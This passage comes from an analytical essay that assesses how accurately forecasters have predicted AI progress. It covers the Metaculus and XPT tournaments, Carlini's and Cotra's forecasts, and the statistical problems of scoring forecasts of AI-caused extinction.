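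He compared forecasts made less than a year ahead with ones made about two years ahead and found no sign that the longer-range forecasts scored worse. Scores were also no better on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question already had between 25 and 100. Some of the tournament's subjects have little to do with AI progress. The questions on supercomputers, for instance, mostly concerned machines that run scientific simulations. Most outcomes also came before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the 0.70 measures forecasting in a slower and quieter period.

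In 2023, Metaculus ran its own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, 88 of them about quantities. Prieto reports that Metaculus's forecasts did clearly better than chance on both the quantity questions and the rest, but worse than across the whole site, as in the tournament.

### Overconfidence that needs no outcome

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before any question had resolved. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half of them called for a probability and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

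For one question, Carlini's readers each gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini found that no percentage lay inside more than half of these ranges, so at most half of the readers could be right, whatever happened. Any of them could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain to be right. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes the overconfidence as consistent across all the questions.

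The argument works because coverage is an average over people. If half a group says 20 to 40 and the other half says 60 to 80, at least half must miss, whatever the result. Calibrated people could split like this on an occasional question but not on most, because their average coverage over many questions has to be 90%.

Carlini's check can detect overconfidence only when people disagree. If everyone had given the same absurdly narrow range, they could all still have been right, so the check would have found nothing. It also doesn't show which camp is overconfident. Carlini thinks both are, including the people who expect AI to take everyone's job and those who think language models will never do anything useful. The outcomes that could show who was overconfident won't be known until 2027 and 2030.

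Carlini's result looks much worse than the AI Digest coverage, though both groups were self-selected readers of a website about AI. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting about a year ahead, could see the current values, and gave 80% intervals instead of 90%. People often find it hard to widen their ranges enough when moving from 80% to 90%. AI Digest's forecasters may also have been lucky with the seven outcomes, whereas no outcome on the programming question could have given Carlini's readers good coverage.

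### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the LEAP expert panel's forecasts for a harder programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the institute will resolve the 2026 question at 33% or more. It concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as participants in its earlier XPT tournament also did on three benchmarks.

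The forecast did miss, but the percentages make the jump look larger than it was. A commenter on the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that those four had not. The median expert had in effect predicted that the best model would go from one problem to two.

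We can't tell from the published medians whether the experts were also overconfident. An expert with a median of 14% would have been too low either way, but suitably unsure with a 90th percentile of 40% and too sure with one of 20%. The panel disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030. The institute gives more of the distribution for the value of top AI companies per employee in 2026. The median expert put a 25% chance on $13 million or less and a 25% chance on $21 million or more. The outcome will be known after the end of the year.

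Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published fuller distributions for 2026. She had come third in the AI Digest survey, although she overestimated almost every benchmark and predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median and the 20th and 80th percentiles for several quantities at the end of the year:

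| Quantity | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | −10 points | +4 points | +8 points |

An AI system's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. The best system in January had a horizon of just under 5 hours. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her median forecast for the end of the year now looked much too low. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by then, more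 than twice the 80th percentile of the forecast she had made less than two months earlier.

Cotra's original forecast may never get a proper score, because METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of the newest models reliably. The suite had only 19 software tasks that take a person more than 8 hours, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. If we know only that the horizon exceeds 16 hours in December, an analyst can score only the probability that Cotra put above 16 hours, which was nearly 80%. She would do well on that score even if the true horizon were 200 hours. Forecasts of an arrival date have the same limitation before the event happens, when an analyst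 can score only the probability placed after today's date.

Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), reported Anthropic's annualized revenue for the end of July, and Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), reported OpenAI's for September. If these reports, which both relied on unnamed sources, are right, the two companies' combined revenue had already passed Cotra's median of $110 billion but was well inside her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. She also gave a median of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the leading model at 167 in September, so that forecast may turn out very close.

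Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she graded them as of 13 August, and two AI models did much of the work. Of the easier five, she judged that AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably produced a passable visual novel. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and hadn't found a convincing AI-made four-minute film. Of the harder five, only writing a publishable mathematics paper seemed arguably done. AI had found proofs that might merit publication, but critics doubted that it could write them up well enough.

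She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate is provisional, because a milestone could be counted as reached in August but not as missed until December. She had also picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

The Brier score at the end of the year may not show whether she was too cautious. If AI manages four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, as she expected, her average Brier score will be 0.16. If it manages all five easier tasks and two of the harder ones, her average will also be 0.16, because her better score on the easier tasks offsets her worse score on the harder ones. Comparing the seven successes with the five she expected would show the bias.

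Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that computing power was mostly on schedule but that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how large that speedup was in early 2025. Because the scenario is a single path, its errors can't show whether its writers' uncertainty was too narrow.

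### Low medians, narrow distributions and zeros

When an AI result surprises people, critics often say that forecasters "gave it no chance". They may mean that the forecasters' medians were too low, that their distributions were too narrow, or that they gave the result zero probability. Each fault needs a different correction, and a single bad score can't identify which one occurred. For example, a result may land at the 99th percentile because the distribution had the right width but was centered too low, or because it had a sensible median but far too little spread.

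Over many questions, the percentiles at which the true values fall can distinguish medians that are too low from distributions that are too narrow. In the tournament that Prieto analysed, the true values on benchmark questions fell at too high a percentile on average, which suggests that the medians were too low. The cases where forecasters overestimated also suggest too little spread below the median, though a strong bias in the forecasts of computing power and paper counts could produce the same result.

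The main fault in the AI Digest survey's forecasts of AI company revenue was that the median was too low. The outcome was nearly twice the median forecast, yet more than half of the forecasters' intervals contained it. That fell short of 80% coverage, but a higher growth rate would have improved the forecasts more than wider intervals. The LEAP experts' median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were also too low, but medians alone don't justify a stronger criticism.

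Carlini's readers gave the clearest example of too little spread, because no possible answer to the programming question would have fallen within 90% of their intervals. Hypermind's MATH forecast for 2022 was also too narrow, and its median was 38 points too low. It gave almost no probability to a jump that a published method then produced within a year.

None of these studies documents a forecaster giving zero probability to what happened. A forecaster who gives an 80% interval still leaves a 20% probability for results outside it. Metaculus adds a floor to every distribution, so its crowd can't give zero to any result in the range. Any bell-shaped curve would give even the MATH result a finite log score, though a very bad one. A few people in the AI Digest survey made the opposite error and forecast RE-Bench scores that were probably unachievable. Their forecasts were above 1.82, the average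 of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks, and Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered that maximum at all.

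## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's resolved questions show

Most of the AI forecasts scored so far came from readers of a website or members of a forecasting platform, so they can't show whether AI specialists forecast better than skilled generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to both groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The questions covered the next few years and human extinction by 2100, so researchers can check whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about the long run.

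### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute, reverses these numbers. The breakdown in the institute's original report confirms that there were 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 who study long-run risks in general. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

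Participants first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.

That paper counts 59 questions, while the institute counts 172, probably because it treats each date as a separate question. For example, participants gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 that AGI exists. When a question asked for a date, they gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. One such question concerned an AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old video game. The superforecasters'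 median answers were 2035, 2060 and 2120.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the people who made them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on the results, points out that most of the prize money was for something other than predicting extinction.

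The two sides spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, complained that the debate covered too many questions. He also said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and usually waiting more than a week for feedback. Another commenter there put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Participants might have scored better if they had answered fewer questions.

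### AI moved faster than both groups expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its 2025 accuracy study, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. The domain experts for these questions are the AI experts.

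| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after Minerva's jump on MATH. They had time to account for that surprise but still underestimated progress.

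The summary doesn't define the probability of an achieved outcome. For the Olympiad, it is presumably the chance the group gave to a gold medal by the time AI won one. For a benchmark, it most likely means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since no sensible forecaster would put 43.5% on one exact score. The institute also describes all three scores as higher than anticipated, which fits probabilities below 50%. The figures could instead be the chance of a score within some range around the actual one, but they would then mean little without the width of that range.

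If the most likely reading is right, the MATH result fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th percentile of the experts'. The MMLU result fell at the 93rd and 75th percentiles, and the QuALITY result at the 80th and 57th. All three were above both groups' medians but inside their 90% intervals. The Olympiad gold came before the superforecasters' 5% quantile, so it was the only result outside an interval.

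A calibrated forecaster's figures in this table would average about 50% in the long run. If each group were a single calibrated forecaster and the four results were independent, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But advances in language models contributed to all four results. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The real chances lie somewhere in between, so the four questions count more clearly against the superforecasters than against the experts.

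These probabilities show the direction of the error, but they don't rank the groups fairly. The threshold on each benchmark is the actual score, so a forecaster certain of a perfect score on all three would get 100% in every row. A proper scoring rule would penalise that forecast for being too high.

The Olympiad medal can be scored as a yes-or-no event. The superforecasters' 2.3% gets a log score of −3.8 and the experts' 8.6% gets −2.5, a difference of 1.3 nats. Both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

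The Olympiad question asked when AI would win the medal, so the study includes it only because AI has won. Scoring only events that have happened favours people who predicted early dates, but the bias is probably slight here. On the unresolved question about the more general AI system, the 5% quantile was 2035 for superforecasters and 2029 for domain experts. Neither group put much probability on the years before 2025, so scoring that question up to today's date would hardly change the comparison.

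A more serious problem is that the experts' figures may depend on very few people. Hadshar reports that only five domain experts answered the question about Bostrom, and nine gave a date for the more general system. During the tournament, five domain experts gave a median probability of 25% that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 domain experts answered the same question in a later survey, the median was 5%. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts behind the benchmark figures. If it was equally small, one or two people could account for much of the experts' lead. Astral Codex Ten also quotes an analysis that found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030.

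### Why the groups tied overall

Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

The summary doesn't name the scoring rule or explain how the institute turned scores into standard deviations. A common method is to subtract the average score on each question from each participant's score, divide by the standard deviation of the scores on that question, and then average each person's results over all the questions she answered. This puts dollars, tonnes and probabilities on one scale, but it changes how much each error matters.

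Suppose half the participants give a nuclear attack a 1% chance and AI winning the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, while the other half give them 5% and 8.6%. No attack happens, and AI wins the gold. The first half's Brier score is better by 0.002 on the attack and worse by 0.12 on the medal, so it does much worse overall. Standardising the scores on each question puts the two halves two standard deviations apart on both, in opposite directions, so they tie. If the institute used this method, a group could make up for a large error about AI by being slightly more accurate about an event that never happened.

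Rare events can produce a tie even without standardising. On the log score, a forecast of 8.6% beats one of 2.3% by 1.3 nats if the event happens and loses by 0.07 nats if it doesn't. The two forecasts therefore tie overall when one such event happens for about every 20 that don't.

Only four of the 38 questions, about a tenth, are also about AI. If every question had equal weight, a lead of one standard deviation on those four would add only 0.11 standard deviations to the experts' average lead across all 38. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, which would lower that average.

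| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

On climate, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. The experts also predicted faster change on AI, where their forecasts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters' were. They may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own subject. Results from two fields aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the climate results are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of expertise.

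In the 2025 study, the experts look better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but not on the other subjects. Astral Codex Ten had already said in 2023 that the experts looked better, citing a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million.

### The public, simple rules and the median

Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Knowledge and forecasting skill probably explain much of the gap, though the participants also had months to discuss and revise their forecasts.

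Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly along an existing trend.

Always predicting no change can score better on such questions than other forecasts without being a better forecast. If 30 independent events each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who says 0% every time outscores someone who reports the true 1%.

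The no-change rule could have missed the AI results badly and still scored well on average, because cautious forecasts did well on most of the other questions. Taken literally, the rule gives zero probability to AI's first Olympiad gold, so the study must have used a score that stays finite when an event given zero probability happens, or given the rule some probability of change.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move that participant to about the 84th percentile. This gain is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so on questions like these, asking several people matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A median also can't correct an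 error that most people share, and most participants underestimated AI progress.

### Accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

One aim of the tournament was to learn whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts deserve trust. The answer was important for AI because the median domain expert thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

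A test like this can miss a moderate link. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. But scores on 38 questions partly reflect luck, which weakens any correlation with them. If participants' risk estimates are stable, the correlation that researchers should expect to see is

true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. The summary gives no reliability for the accuracy scores. If it were 30%, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16, and the test would detect it only a little more than half the time. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from about −0.28 to 0.28. The study is therefore decent evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk, but not against a modest one. If some participants skipped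 many questions, the evidence is weaker still.

Adding more short-run questions would reduce the role of luck in the scores, but it might not show who is right about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not particularly extreme short-run ones. Suppose two people both give a benchmark result in 2024 a 20% chance, but one gives extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance and the other 20%. They get the same score on the benchmark question whatever happens. Short-run questions can distinguish the two forecasters only if their disagreement about extinction comes from different expectations about the next few years.

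Combining subjects in one accuracy score may also hide a link between accuracy and worry about AI. Someone who expects every kind of technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate questions. If such people also worry more about AI, the two effects would partly cancel in the overall score, much as errors in opposite directions cancelled in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed. The summary doesn't report a separate correlation for the AI questions, and one would be hard to interpret because there were so few questions and language models were behind most of the results.

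The results still weaken two common arguments about extinction risk. Superforecasters' accuracy in this tournament is weak support for their low estimates, because the experts were about as accurate. The experts' better AI forecasts don't do much to support their high estimates either, since participants with better overall scores didn't give systematically higher risks. This doesn't make the two sets of estimates equally plausible, but people have to weigh them on other grounds.

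Another possible guide is how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls intersubjective accuracy. In its 2023 announcement, the institute reported that the people who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Predicting others' forecasts well may be a sign of good judgment, but people whose views are typical of a group can also find it easier to guess what the group thinks. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high others' forecasts of long-run risk would be. Someone who predicts other participants' forecasts well may still predict events poorly, and the summary of the 2025 study doesn't cover whether the same people were good at both.

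The questions due in 2030 will give a better test, because the groups disagree more about some of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. The experts' log score on this question will be 2.2 nats better than the superforecasters' if he does, and 0.08 nats worse if he doesn't.

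## What can be scored in forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasters with similar expectations for AI over the next few years can differ more than a hundredfold in the probability they give to it destroying humanity. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, according to Astral Codex Ten. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% and 20%.

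Individual forecasts differ much more than the medians do. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum post analysing the tournament's data, converts each answer into a yearly risk. When these are converted back to risks over the whole period, and answers of exactly zero are left out, the middle 90% of forecasts for AI-caused extinction range from about one in a million to 37%. The lowest nonzero forecast is one in 100 billion and the highest is about 92%.

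In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* gives their forecasts of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, by 2100. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%.

In surveys, AI researchers give estimates nearer the concerned end of the range. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents gave at least 25% when three wordings of the question are combined. Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, gave a median of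 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
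| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Some of the variation comes from the wording. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked one group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, and another group about the same outcome caused by a failure to control advanced AI. The second can't be more probable, because it is one way the first could happen, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Some also comes from who was asked, since people who choose to work on existential risk probably already thought it was high.

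### How many questions it would take

Suppose two forecasters answer a long series of questions about unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1%. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. Under any strictly proper score, the first should end up ahead, but she can be behind for a long time by chance.

Let m be her average lead per question and s the standard deviation of that lead. After n questions her expected total lead is nm, and luck typically moves the total by s√n. Her expected lead equals two standard errors when nm = 2s√n, so the number of questions needed is

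n = 4s²/m².

Under the log score, she gains ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303 nats, on her rival when an event happens. She loses ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905 nats, when it doesn't. Her average lead is therefore

m = 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141.

The lead takes only two values, which are 2.312 apart, so its standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × 2.312, or 0.230. The formula gives about 1,070 questions.

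Under the Brier score, she gains 0.999² − 0.99², or 0.0179, when an event happens and loses 0.01² − 0.001², or 0.000099, when it doesn't. Her lead per question averages 0.000081, the square of the difference between the two forecasts, and has a standard deviation of 0.00179. The formula now gives about 1,960 questions.

The Brier score needs more questions than the log score because more of the events must happen before the forecaster who is right takes the lead. The share that happen must exceed 0.55% for her to lead on the Brier score, but only 0.39% on the log score, and bad luck is more likely to keep the share below the higher threshold.

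The XPT had only 172 questions, far too few to distinguish between these two forecasters. Fewer questions are enough when forecasters disagree more. The next table assumes that the higher forecast is the true probability in each case.

| Forecasts | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 1,070 | 1,960 |
| 3% and 0.38% (the XPT medians) | 390 | 680 |
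| 20% and 0.12% (concerned and sceptical groups) | 26 | 65 |

Even a short tournament of 26 questions would require 26 independent chances for AI to destroy humanity, and there is only one. Splitting the century into yearly questions doesn't create more, because the yearly log scores for an event that never happens add up to exactly the log score for the whole period.

### One world and no survivors

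If humanity survives to 2100, someone could score the extinction forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.38% would beat the AI experts' 3% by 0.027 nats. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' forecast a 50.7% chance of being right. The sceptics would beat the concerned group by 0.22 nats, which would move a reader who started at even odds to 55.5% in the sceptics' favour.

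If humanity goes extinct, nobody calculates the experts' much larger lead. A forecaster who cares only about scores that someone will live to announce therefore has no reason to be honest. Suppose she believes extinction has probability p and reports q. Her Brier penalty counts only if people survive, so she expects a penalty of

(1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q is zero, whatever she believes. The log score has the same problem. Scoring only after disasters rewards people who always predict disaster, and scoring only after survival rewards people who never do.

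Forecasts for earlier dates don't help much either. The median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2030 a one-in-a-million chance, and the median AI expert gave it 0.02%, which is 200 times as high. But if humanity survives 2030, the median superforecaster's logarithmic score will be better than the median expert's by only 0.0002 nats.

Organisers can score forecasts of disasters that leave most people alive in the ordinary way, and they can choose a threshold low enough that such events may occur. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the LEAP panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

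In LEAP, the superforecasters were more worried than the experts about serious AI accidents, whereas in the XPT they were much less worried about extinction. LEAP has different members, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a forecast of serious AI accidents measures something other than belief in extinction. An accident that kills 60 people would improve the superforecasters' score by only 0.12 nats relative to the experts' and would provide very little evidence about the much larger dispute over extinction.

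### Answers of exactly zero

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven of the 163 XPT participants who forecast AI-caused extinction by 2100 gave it a probability of exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters. The five participants out of 157 who gave zero to extinction from any cause were all superforecasters, and ten out of 161 gave zero to extinction by nuclear weapons. There seems to be no such count for the tournament's questions about catastrophes short of extinction.

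Zeros were far more common in AI Impacts' surveys. In 2022, a quarter of the researchers gave a 0% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The median answer was 5%, and 48% of the respondents gave at least 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) found that 9% of the 2022 respondents gave at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% can have given the bad outcome a 0% chance.

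Rounding probably accounts for most of the zeros in the AI Impacts surveys. The question had five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. A researcher who gave the worst outcome a one-in-a-million chance would have had to type 0.0001 for it and something like 49.9999 for another outcome, and most people would round these to 0 and 50.

This explanation is weaker for the XPT, where participants could enter chances as small as one in 100 billion, and some did. They had also spent months on the questions. Some may have used zero to mean "too small to bother with", and others may have believed that AI couldn't kill nearly everyone by 2100. It's impossible to tell these apart from the numbers alone, but the organisers of a future tournament could ask anyone who enters zero whether one in a billion would be too high.

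AI Impacts kept the zeros in its median, where a zero counts the same as any other low answer. The forum post calls them nonsensical and leaves them out of all its averages. Excluding them matters most for the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and so can't include a zero.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Geometric mean for AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.43% |
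| Replaced by one in a million | 0.30% |
| Replaced by one in a quadrillion | 0.12% |
| Kept as zero | 0% |

The number an analyst substitutes for seven of the 163 answers can thus cut the pooled forecast by more than two-thirds. Leaving those answers out avoids an arbitrary choice but raises the average, because it drops the participants who thought the risk was lowest. The median is the better summary here because it can be calculated without replacing or dropping any answers.

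A forecaster who gives extinction zero probability can never receive a bad score. If extinction doesn't happen, her score is perfect, and if it does, nobody will be left to record the infinite penalty under the log score. She does risk that penalty if she gives zero probability to a catastrophe with survivors, because they could score her forecast.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored against the outcome in time, so some researchers score them against other people's forecasts instead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters into groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the best way to match the others is to work out the most accurate answer. The method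 doesn't require an observed outcome, so it also works for questions that no event can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or an ordinary proper score based on the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

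This is good evidence that forecasters work as hard at predicting other people as at predicting events. But the experiment had to use questions that were soon settled. Forecasters could find facts relevant to those questions and expect the others to find them too. There are few such facts about extinction by 2100. If two groups each expect the other to say 5%, both can get a perfect reciprocal score by saying 5%, whether the true risk is 50% or one in a million.

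The method also has a problem when the two groups are known to disagree. A concerned expert who believes the risk is 20% but has to predict the superforecasters' median should answer about 0.38%. She would score well without revealing anything about her own belief.

The distance between the prediction and the median also has to be measured on the right scale. If the other group's median is 0.38% and a forecaster predicts 0.038%, her prediction is too low by a factor of ten, but her squared error is only about 0.00001, close to the perfect score of zero. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold error would count the same at every level of risk.

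In their 2022 paper on judgments of existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest also using such measures to score people on how well they predict which explanations others will find insightful, or which ways of reducing a risk others will judge most effective. These scores could help identify who understands the debate, but not who is right about the risk.

A proxy score also replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts, but the forecaster states her own belief rather than predicting theirs. The organisers score her belief against a consensus forecast, treating the consensus as the true probability. Her expected Brier score worsens with the square of her distance from the consensus, so the forecaster closest to it does best.

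Proxy scores are attractive because they are fast. They remove the luck of the outcome, so organisers can compare forecasters before any question has closed. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that identified the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes on the order of 100 questions to separate accurate forecasters from lucky ones, which took the project nine months.

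The resolved XPT questions give some support for scoring forecasts by their closeness to a consensus. The median forecast on those questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, so being close to the median was probably a sign of accuracy. For extinction, though, the ranking depends on whose median the organisers use as the consensus. A forecast of 0.38% beats one of 3% if they use the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but loses to it if they use the AI experts' median. Such proxy scores can help find people who forecast ordinary events well, but on a question that divides the best-informed groups, they reflect the organisers' opinion about which group to trust.

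### Questions chosen to divide the camps

The 2023 collaboration tried to replace the distant outcome with nearer ones. It had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. Over April and May, the two sides looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calls these questions cruxes.

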